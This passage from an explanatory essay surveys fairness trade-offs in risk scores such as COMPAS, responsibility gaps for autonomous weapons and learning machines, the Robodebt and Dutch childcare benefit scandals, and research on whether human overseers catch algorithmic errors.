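If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, only *p* / (1 − *p*) can differ. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which is why the ratio is four to one.

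Suppose a court wants to reduce group A's rate of wrongful flags to 10%, to match group B's. The score may then flag only 50 of group A's 500 non-reoffenders. If 60% of its flags must still be right, it can flag only 75 reoffenders and will miss the other 425. The court could instead raise group B's rate to 40%. The score would then wrongly flag 320 people in group B, and even if it caught all 200 reoffenders, only 38% of its flags would be right.

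*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concluded that no score can satisfy every kind of fairness at once, except in trivial cases. In this example, the conflict would disappear if the two base rates were equal or the score made no mistakes, but making fewer mistakes would not be enough. If the score improved to catch 80% of reoffenders, with 80% of its flags correct, it would wrongly flag 20% of non-reoffenders in group A and 5% in group B. Both groups would be better off, but group A's rate would still be four times group B's. Engineers who object to the number of people wrongly flagged should therefore support the improvement, but those who object to the inequality between groups may see no progress.

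Which measure matters more depends partly on what officials do with the flag. If they jail the people flagged, each wrongful flag can take away someone's freedom, and a system that does this four times as often to one group is hard to defend. If they offer help finding work, a wrongful flag does little harm, and it matters more that reoffenders in both groups get the help. The base rates are also open to doubt, because the data record arrests and charges, not crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will appear to reoffend more often, which distorts both sides' measures.

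In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) questioned whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people did. They recruited 400 people online to read short descriptions of Broward County defendants, including age, sex and criminal record, and guess who would reoffend. The majority guess was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The participants also wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, although the descriptions did not mention race. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

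equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that Dressel and Farid had not used an independent sample to check their results. It also accused them of wrongly claiming that COMPAS predicts from 137 inputs, when most of these assess a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. That correction is reasonable, but it makes the result less surprising. If COMPAS itself uses only a few facts, a formula with two of the most useful ones could well match it.

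This does not show that judges are as good as formulas. The volunteers saw a short list of relevant facts and learned after each guess whether they were right, while judges often wait months to find out or never do. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly the same result. But in three other datasets, algorithms did better than people, especially when the volunteers received no feedback. The comparison is therefore better evidence against buying COMPAS than against using a formula.

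A formula can also be accurate but secret. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but would not disclose the specific calculations, which it considered proprietary. A defendant who cannot see how the company produced a score will struggle to show that it is wrong. The students at Cranfield who wanted an explanation would have reason to object to a secret score even if it were accurate. They might accept Dressel and Farid's formula, which uses only two facts and is short enough for a court to print on a card.

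### More accurate surveillance

With more accurate face recognition, police stop fewer people who merely look like a suspect. But the added accuracy can strengthen the objections about privacy, fear and power.

Suppose 10,000 people attend a lawful protest in a square with cameras. A system that correctly identifies half of them gives the police 5,000 correct names mixed with wrong ones, so anyone on the list can plausibly claim to have been misidentified. A system that correctly identifies 99% gives the police a nearly complete record of who came. The more accurate system gives people more reason to fear going to the next protest, and it is more useful to an official who wants to intimidate the organisers.

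Supporters could reply that accuracy lets the police keep less data. If a system can reliably recognise the ten people they are looking for, it can delete everyone else's image within a second, and officers need not question bystanders. This would be an improvement, but it depends on a deletion rule that a later government could reverse.

Engineers who object to surveillance should be careful about complaining of errors. If an engineer tells a manager that a face-recognition program often misidentifies dark-skinned people, the manager can treat this as a bug and fix it, perhaps by collecting more photographs of dark-skinned people. If the engineer really objects to the police being able to identify everyone in a crowd, the fix makes the problem worse by making the program more accurate.

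### How much public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on error

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite opinion polls, such as the Ipsos surveys for Human Rights Watch in which about 61% of respondents worldwide were opposed. These polls do not show how many people would change their minds if the weapons made fewer mistakes. Rosendorf and colleagues tested this in June 2022 with an experiment on 999 American adults.

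The participants read about a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. A commander was choosing between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one to attack a suspected training camp in a village. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers randomly varied what they told each participant about that risk, then asked which drone the commander should use.

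When the scenario gave no figures, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. When both drones were equally likely to hit civilians by mistake, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, which implies a share of about 13%. When the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make the mistake, the odds rose tenfold again, which implies roughly 60%. Making the piloted drone much riskier had no clear further effect, and about a third of people apparently still preferred it.

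People seem to initially assume that the machine is more dangerous. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants who read the scenario without figures put the risk of hitting the wrong people at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so some of the opposition has other causes.

Concern about accountability had little apparent effect on people's choices. Some participants read that military officers were responsible for minimising the risk and would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not make them significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues warn that this statement may have been too weak to reassure anyone. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths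 that an autonomous drone caused, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

A month later, they also asked 836 of the original participants about human dignity. Those who cared more about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many were willing to set the concern aside if that drone was even modestly safer for civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by autonomous drone and death by piloted drone, though 41% thought being killed by a program was less ethical. One participant in the experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". That is close to Asaro's view and supports Sharkey's suspicion that "dignity" is not the best word for what bothers people.

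Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that restrictions on autonomous weapons may be hard to sustain if the weapons become more accurate than people. They advise campaigners to combine warnings about accidents with the argument that automated killing is wrong in itself. This is sensible advice for persuading the public, but the experiment does not show whether the moral argument is correct, and Asaro's objection would be no weaker if most Americans were willing to ignore it.

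The researchers also told the participants the risks, an advantage the public lacks in a real war. A government would normally get such figures from its army or the weapon's manufacturer, and both may want the weapon used. Engineers are better placed than most people to judge how well tests in a desert predict a weapon's performance in a crowded city. Some engineers who would accept a safer weapon in principle may still refuse to build it because they do not believe the figures.

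The choice of enemy may have affected the answers too. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) notes that such experiments have relied almost entirely on American respondents and often used "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Someone who would send an autonomous drone against Boko Haram may not want to send one against conscripts. Respondents also couldn't call off the attack, so even those who opposed both drones had to choose one.

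## Who answers for a machine's decision?

When an official wrongly stops a family's benefit, or a pilot bombs surrendering soldiers, other people can demand an explanation, blame the person who did it and perhaps put them on trial. If a machine does the same thing, it may be unclear whom to blame. Some philosophers argue that there can be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly hold any person responsible, even after a perfect investigation.

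### Programmer, commander, machine

The idea comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to act differently. With simple products, the maker passes this control to the user through the instructions. A user who burns down a house with a normal candle is to blame for the fire, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

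Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement because their programmers gradually lose control over them. In a traditional program, a person wrote every line and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only test it on examples. Some systems also keep learning while in use by trying things and adjusting to the results, and they make mistakes as a normal part of learning.

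"The Responsibility Gap" gives the hypothetical example of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. The owner did not choose it either. The same reasoning applies to a program that wrongly tells a patient that she has cancer.

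One remedy is to have an expert check each result and take responsibility for it. Matthias replies that his cancer program is meant for remote areas with no pathologist, and that nobody would need it if there were one. That holds for his example, but a welfare office has caseworkers who could check the results. Many systems now in use also stop learning before release, so the supplier can at least test the version that will make the decisions. And Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without a proper warning. So someone may be to blame for releasing an unpredictable machine even if nobody could have predicted what it did.

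Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and there is a reason for its decision, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the aircraft's attack.

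The programmers seem blameless unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk. If the aircraft learns from experience, it can also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the commander who sent the aircraft if it really chose its own targets, because the commander's orders would then influence its actions without determining them. He accepts that a commander could answer for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place.

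The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could dismantle it, but Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, and it is hard to see how a machine could suffer. If engineers built one that could, people would have to mourn it as they mourn a soldier, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow combines this with the moral premise that an army may fight only in ways that leave someone answerable for the people it kills. He considers this the least respect an enemy deserves, and thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Courts also cannot deter war crimes if there is never anyone to convict. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Unlike Asaro, who argued about what a person must do before a killing, Sparrow is concerned with whether someone can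 be held responsible afterward.

The argument applies only to weapons that are independent enough that nobody else is to blame for their choices, but not so much like people that they are to blame themselves. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to answer for them. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still more like artillery. An engineer who cites him against a weapon today therefore has to show that it chooses targets this independently, not just that its makers cannot foresee every result.

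Sparrow expects human approval of each attack to avoid the problem only in the short to medium term, because combat will become too fast for people, the enemy can jam the radio link, and an army that insists on approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. Even when a person approves an attack, it may be unclear who is responsible. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because software has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the mark is wrong, the pilot still made the decision, but relied on the software's classification and had no time to check it. A caseworker who relies on a fraud score is in a similar position.

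### Blame for taking the risk

Part of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving cars that distinguishes several responsibility gaps. After an accident, there may be nobody to give a public account of it, nobody to blame or nobody to pay compensation. One of these gaps can exist without the others. For example, a law can make a car company pay for every crash, even if nobody there did anything wrong. Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame, which is harder to assign by law.

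The most direct reply to them is that someone decided to use the machine. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) makes this reply using Sparrow's own comparison of robots to child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. The children were perhaps too young to bear full responsibility for the people they killed, but the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were clearly responsible. It is negligent to give a weapon to a person who lacks the competence to use it, and equally negligent to give one to a robot that lacks it.

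This seems right when unjust killings are likely. It is less clear when the risk is small and everyone has been careful. Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge. Engineers build it to withstand floods up to a certain level, because resisting every conceivable flood would take money from better uses. If the standard was reasonable and the builders met it, nobody is to blame when the kind of rain that falls once in 300 years kills people. They accept that robots could also kill people without anyone being blameworthy, but they do not think this makes the robots impermissible. They think it matters whether the army imposes the risk fairly.

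That makes the argument easier to defend, because governments already set standards for bridges and medicines. But a bridge mostly endangers its users, while a weapon endangers civilians who may not benefit from it and have no say in the standard. An army that sets its own limit on mistaken killings could later describe each one as within the limit. Simpson and Müller therefore think governments have a responsibility to regulate the design and manufacture of such robots.

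Their reply also changes what a commander is guilty of. Suppose an officer sends out a weapon after skipping half its tests, and it kills prisoners. The officer is to blame for recklessness but did not decide to kill prisoners, and a court might reasonably give a lighter sentence than for ordering the killings. Someone who thinks a person must have chosen each death will still see a gap in responsibility. But blaming the officer for recklessness is probably enough for most practical purposes, such as deterring other officers.

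### Signing for the machine in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's premise that somebody must be responsible, but think he overlooked the possibility that someone could volunteer. Before any robot goes to war, a general or politician could publicly agree to answer for whatever it does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This person would have no causal link to a particular killing beyond the agreement, but would have accepted responsibility in return for the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the weapons. They argue only that if an army uses them, someone can still be responsible.

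The proposal works best for explanation and compensation. A named official can be required to appear before parliament, and has a strong reason to demand more tests before signing. The proposal works less well for blame. If a man agrees to go to prison for any crime his neighbour commits, a court that jails him has punished an innocent person, even though he consented. For the official to deserve blame, the signature would have to come with the power to stop the weapon. The official would then be responsible in the ordinary way, for failing to use that power.

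Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem, because it already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition has a similar aim, since it requires someone to understand the system and accept responsibility for it before anything goes wrong.

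### The problem of many hands

Even without a machine, a large organisation can do harm that nobody seems to have caused. One team writes a rule, another approves the money, a lawyer checks one paragraph and a clerk sends the letter. Each contributes a little, and few of them see the whole. Writers on ethics call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which lists it as one of four barriers to accountability, alongside bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it.

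Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine from the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician who entered a certain series of commands too quickly could set off a software fault, and the screen would then wrongly show that the machine had not delivered the dose. So many programmers and executives were involved that it was hard to see the responsibility of the key individuals.

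Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap can say that a learning machine just adds one more hand to the problem of many hands, which would make the problem familiar, though not small. But in a true responsibility gap nobody deserves blame, whereas in an organisation several people may deserve some of it, and an inquiry with the power to demand emails can often find out who. The remedy for the problem of many hands is therefore to record who decided what, and engineers can build systems that keep much of that record.

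### Should some gaps stay open?

Unlike nearly everyone else in the debate, Danaher doesn't think a responsibility gap is always bad. He starts from choices in which every option wrongs somebody. During the Covid pandemic, some doctors had too few ventilators and had to decide which patients would get one. Whatever they chose, they left someone to die, and some of them must have felt guilty. Danaher thinks people often blame such decision-makers unfairly. A machine could make the choice without suffering from it, and society could agree in advance not to look for a culprit.

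One objection is that a lottery would also spare the doctors. Danaher answers that some choices, such as dividing a budget among hospitals, require weighing many considerations, which a lottery cannot do. Another philosopher, Ezio Di Nucci, argues that managers who hand a budget decision to a machine are as responsible for the result as if they had made it themselves. Danaher agrees that they are responsible for deciding to delegate, but compares them to people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who can be right to do so even if the ruling is bad.

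A third worry is that organisations will exploit the excuse. Danaher discusses the charge that Facebook did this when its software generated categories that let advertisers target antisemites. The company blamed the system's complexity, although it controlled and profited from the system. Danaher proposes that officials should have to show publicly, before they delegate anything, that the choice really is tragic, and that an insurance fund should compensate people for unexpected harm.

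With those limits, the argument covers few of the systems that engineers object to. There is a correct answer to whether a claimant had a job in February, and an agency that gets it wrong has made a mistake rather than a tragic choice. Deciding whether to shoot soldiers who have surrendered is not a dilemma either.

### The nearest human takes the blame

If people expect someone to answer for a machine, they may blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that operators of automated systems can absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the parts of a car that collapse in a crash to protect the people inside.

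One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks because they did not want to stop the reactor.

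In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports focused on the crew's confusion. Elish points out that the plane tilted so steeply that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers watching an automated system fly and had little practice taking over from it.

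The case most relevant to human oversight is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and brake if necessary. Its software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car did not work while Uber's system was driving. The day after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. In 2019 prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

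Vasquez bore some responsibility. Police said that she had been streaming a television programme, and braking was her job. But Uber had designed that job, and people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Elish argues that operators are blamed out of proportion to their control, not that they are innocent. Her cases cannot show how often this happens, because she chose famous accidents. She also offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. By the time the overdoses became public, months of inquiries had traced them to the software, and newspapers blamed the computer.

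When engineers ask for a human in control because they want someone to be accountable, a company can meet the request by hiring an overseer, giving her little time or information, and pointing to her signature when something goes wrong. She then fills the responsibility gap on paper, while the people who chose the software, set its thresholds and decided how many cases she must review become harder to identify. Engineers who care about accountability would have to ask for those people's names to be recorded too.

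### Robodebt

Governments have tested these theories in practice. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Claimants had to report their income every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the tax office's records of annual income. If the two did not match and the claimant could not explain why, the software often divided the annual income equally among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

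Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Under a simplified rule with hypothetical figures, she would get A$550 a fortnight if she had no income and lose 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight | First half, in work | Second half, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
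| What the software assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her real income | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | A$0 | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Her A$26,000, spread over 26 fortnights, comes to A$1,000 each. The software counts this as undeclared income in each of her 13 fortnights of unemployment and calculates that she owes A$450 for each, or A$5,850. A 10% recovery fee, which the department often added, raises the total to A$6,435. She actually owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only if income is steady, and many people who claim unemployment benefits have recently lost or found a job.

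Under the older system, staff would typically have contacted her employer before raising a debt. They had dealt with about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, but by late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Claimants had to find payslips from up to six years earlier to prove that they owed nothing, and debt collectors then contacted some of those who could not.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*. According to his judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It had already agreed to repay the money and cancel the remaining debts, and the settlement added A$112 million. The judge thought the evidence pointed to a massive blunder and did not show that ministers or senior officials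 had known the scheme was unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its *Report* in 2023 after finding evidence that the court had not seen. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. An early proposal noted that the law might have to change, but the version that went to cabinet said no change was needed. The commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". It had heard from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

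Matthias's theory explains very little of this, because the software did not learn or do anything unexpected. It divided one number by another, and anyone who tested it on a person with six months' work could have seen the fault. Many hands were involved, and two departments, several ministers and their lawyers each knew part of the story, but the commission could still say who had known what. It found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the proposal to mislead cabinet because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had known the proposal was misleading and said nothing. Morrison rejected the finding against him.

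The consequences for officials were modest compared with the harm. Campbell resigned from the public service in 2023. A year later, the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and her successor, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Some of those still employed received fines or demotions, but the commission could not punish those who had left. Australia's anti-corruption agency at first declined to investigate six people the inquiry had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. Taxpayers have paid the compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to add A$475 million after the inquiry's findings strengthened the claimants' case.

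Some people inside the system had objected in time to limit the damage. Colleen Taylor, an official who checked claimants' debts, wrote to Campbell in early 2017 explaining what was going wrong, but the scheme continued. That March, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to a court, whose ruling would have bound it in other cases. It kept sending the letters, and the government did not renew Carney's appointment that September. The department conceded that averaging did not prove a debt only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a claimant with legal aid.

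Elish's theory fits the scheme, except that the blame fell mostly on the claimants, whom the department treated as having failed to report their income or keep their payslips. An overseer might not have helped them, since an official ordered to accept averaging as proof would have approved the woman's debt of A$5,850 and added their own name to the decision.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

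In the Netherlands, officials did make the decisions about the allowance that working parents can claim towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning risk model to help choose which claims its staff should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff who reviewed a flagged claim did not learn why the model had given it a high score. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used.

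The harm came largely from how officials then treated the parents. They read the law as all or nothing. If a family's childcare cost €10,000 and the state paid €8,000 of it, parents who could prove that they had paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share might have to repay the whole €8,000. The administration also refused many parents a payment plan because it classed them as fraudsters. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes or jobs. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

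The Dutch data-protection authority reported in 2020 that the risk model's indicators had unlawfully included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. It also found that in 2018 the administration still held records of 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationality, which it did not need to decide claims. It later imposed a €2.75 million fine, which one part of the state paid to another.

Matthias's argument is slightly stronger here, since perhaps nobody could have explained why the model gave a particular mother a high score. But people chose to give it data on citizenship, and people decided that a missing €500 should cost a family €8,000. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax administration, the courts and parliament itself, which had demanded a hard line on fraud. That may be accurate, but individuals can escape blame when so many share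 it. Prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation, saying that the state was immune for such work and that they saw no sign that individual officials had committed the alleged offences.

A week later the whole cabinet resigned. This was close to what Champagne and Tonkens propose, because the ministers answered for decisions that most of them had not made. Resigning had few consequences for them. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, won the election in March and formed a new government the following January. The state promised each affected family at least €30,000, but working out who qualified for more took years.

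As in Australia, an insider had given a warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits department, wrote a memo advising that the administration had acted wrongly towards parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman took a similar view that August in a report criticising the treatment of 232 families in the same case. Palmen's superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. In December 2024 she became the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents.

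## Do human overseers catch the machine's errors?

Insiders noticed what was wrong with both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare checks, and they warned their superiors. But an agency that relies on human oversight expects its ordinary staff to do something more routine, which is to reject the wrong flags among many plausible ones without also rejecting the right ones. Researchers have tested whether volunteers, doctors, judges and child-protection workers can do this. Most of the results are discouraging, but in one of the best field studies the overseers did catch errors.

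### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads overseers to make two kinds of error. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission when they act on a wrong alert despite evidence against it. Much of the early research came from aviation, where pilots in highly automated cockpits sometimes wait for an alert instead of reading the instruments. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had some volunteers fly a simulated aircraft with a warning aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, these volunteers noticed it less often than those who had only the gauges.

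Police officers can accept incorrect matches from face recognition systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of live face recognition in London, where officers judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people dismiss good advice from a program, typically after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to predict how well students would do on an MBA course. Those who had watched a statistical model make the same predictions were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. In later experiments, people were more willing to use such a model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

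*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that the kind of task affects whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend. Nobody can predict reoffending reliably, so anyone who uses a risk score for long will see it fail. Time pressure and complicated tasks make automation bias worse, while having to account for the decision to others reduces it.

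Caseworkers who trust the software less will reject more of its wrong flags, but probably more of its right ones too. An agency therefore cannot reduce both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected flags by telling its staff to be more sceptical. To see whether caseworkers can tell wrong flags from right ones, it needs to compare the rates at which they reject each, because the total number of overrides combines the two.

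### Volunteers and doctors

*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises three tests that Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen proposed for people who use risk scores. People should predict more accurately with the score than without it. They should know how accurate they and the score are, and rely on the score accordingly. They should also respond to the score in the same way whatever the race or sex of the person being assessed.

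In their first experiment, published in 2019, Green and Chen recruited more than 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The participants read short descriptions of defendants and estimated how likely each was to be arrested again or miss court if released. People who saw a risk score predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate the score was. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that they were also more likely to raise their estimate above the score when the defendant was black.

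A second experiment that year added decisions about loans and tried several ways of presenting the score. Some helped, including asking people for their own prediction before showing them the score, but explaining the score did not. Participants failed the tests of reliability and fairness under every presentation.

These volunteers were untrained and knew only a few facts about each defendant, and the score already used much of the same information. Older research comparing experts with formulas gave little reason to expect that they could improve on it. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant is better placed to catch errors, because she can learn facts that the formula didn't use.

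Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the software, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the software was better. This is a problem for agencies, which often buy software because they believe it is better than their staff.

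Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For some of them, the researchers put mistakes into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and did not involve real patients, but the doctors had medical knowledge and recent training in AI, which is more than most caseworkers will have.

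Other experiments suggest that people do not defer to machines more than to human experts. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants a prediction, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and some evidence against it. Participants, including 1,345 civil servants, followed the two about equally often. In one experiment, 904 members of the public followed the advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not, perhaps because they took part shortly after the childcare benefits affair. If people defer to any confident adviser, replacing the software with a human expert would not solve the problem.

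Explanations may make decisions fairer even if they do little for accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an evaluation of parole decisions, reports that people decided more fairly when given explanations about fairness. But as the COMPAS dispute showed, decisions that are fairer by one measure may be less fair by another, and they can still contain many mistakes.

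### Judges who can ignore the score

Judges have more experience than online volunteers, and more freedom to disagree with a score. Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, partly to identify people convicted of non-violent crimes who could safely avoid prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change. They found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* adds that only some of the judges seemed to take the scores into account, and that the scores' influence faded over time.

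One reason was that judges were lenient to young defendants, whom the scores rated as risky because young people reoffend more. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, since a 19-year-old is arguably less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A judge who overrides the score for this reason may have understood the score well. Researchers who count an override as a mistake whenever it leads to more reoffending assume that the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime.

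That defence does not cover all the overrides. Green cites studies finding that judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher to black defendants than to white ones with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. In both ways, human oversight widened the racial gap in who went to jail.

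In all these comparisons, other things may have changed when the scores arrived. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. In randomly selected cases, the judge deciding on release saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, along with a recommendation. In the other cases, the judge decided without them.

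In early data from nearly 1,900 cases, the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Weak evidence suggested that the judge became stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky and more lenient with women. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues later analyzed the trial and found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that letting the tool decide alone would have made them less accurate. The trial covered only one county, so other judges might respond differently.

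The simulation of New York bail decisions projected large gains if the program's choices took effect. The Wisconsin trial suggests that a city may get very few of those gains if it only shows judges a score.

### The faulty score in Allegheny County

None of these studies shows what happens when a working system breaks and staff have not been warned. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. If the worker misses a dangerous home, a child may be hurt, but an unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family that did nothing wrong.

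In August 2016 Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or reported again. The call worker sees one score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk for any child in the case. If the risk of removal reaches 18 for any child, investigation is "mandatory", although a supervisor can approve an exception.

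The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding wrong values into the model, often zeros where a family had a record. Many scores were only slightly off, but some were far too low or too high. The researchers could recalculate the correct scores, so they could check whether staff had followed the scores they saw. They examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

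Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

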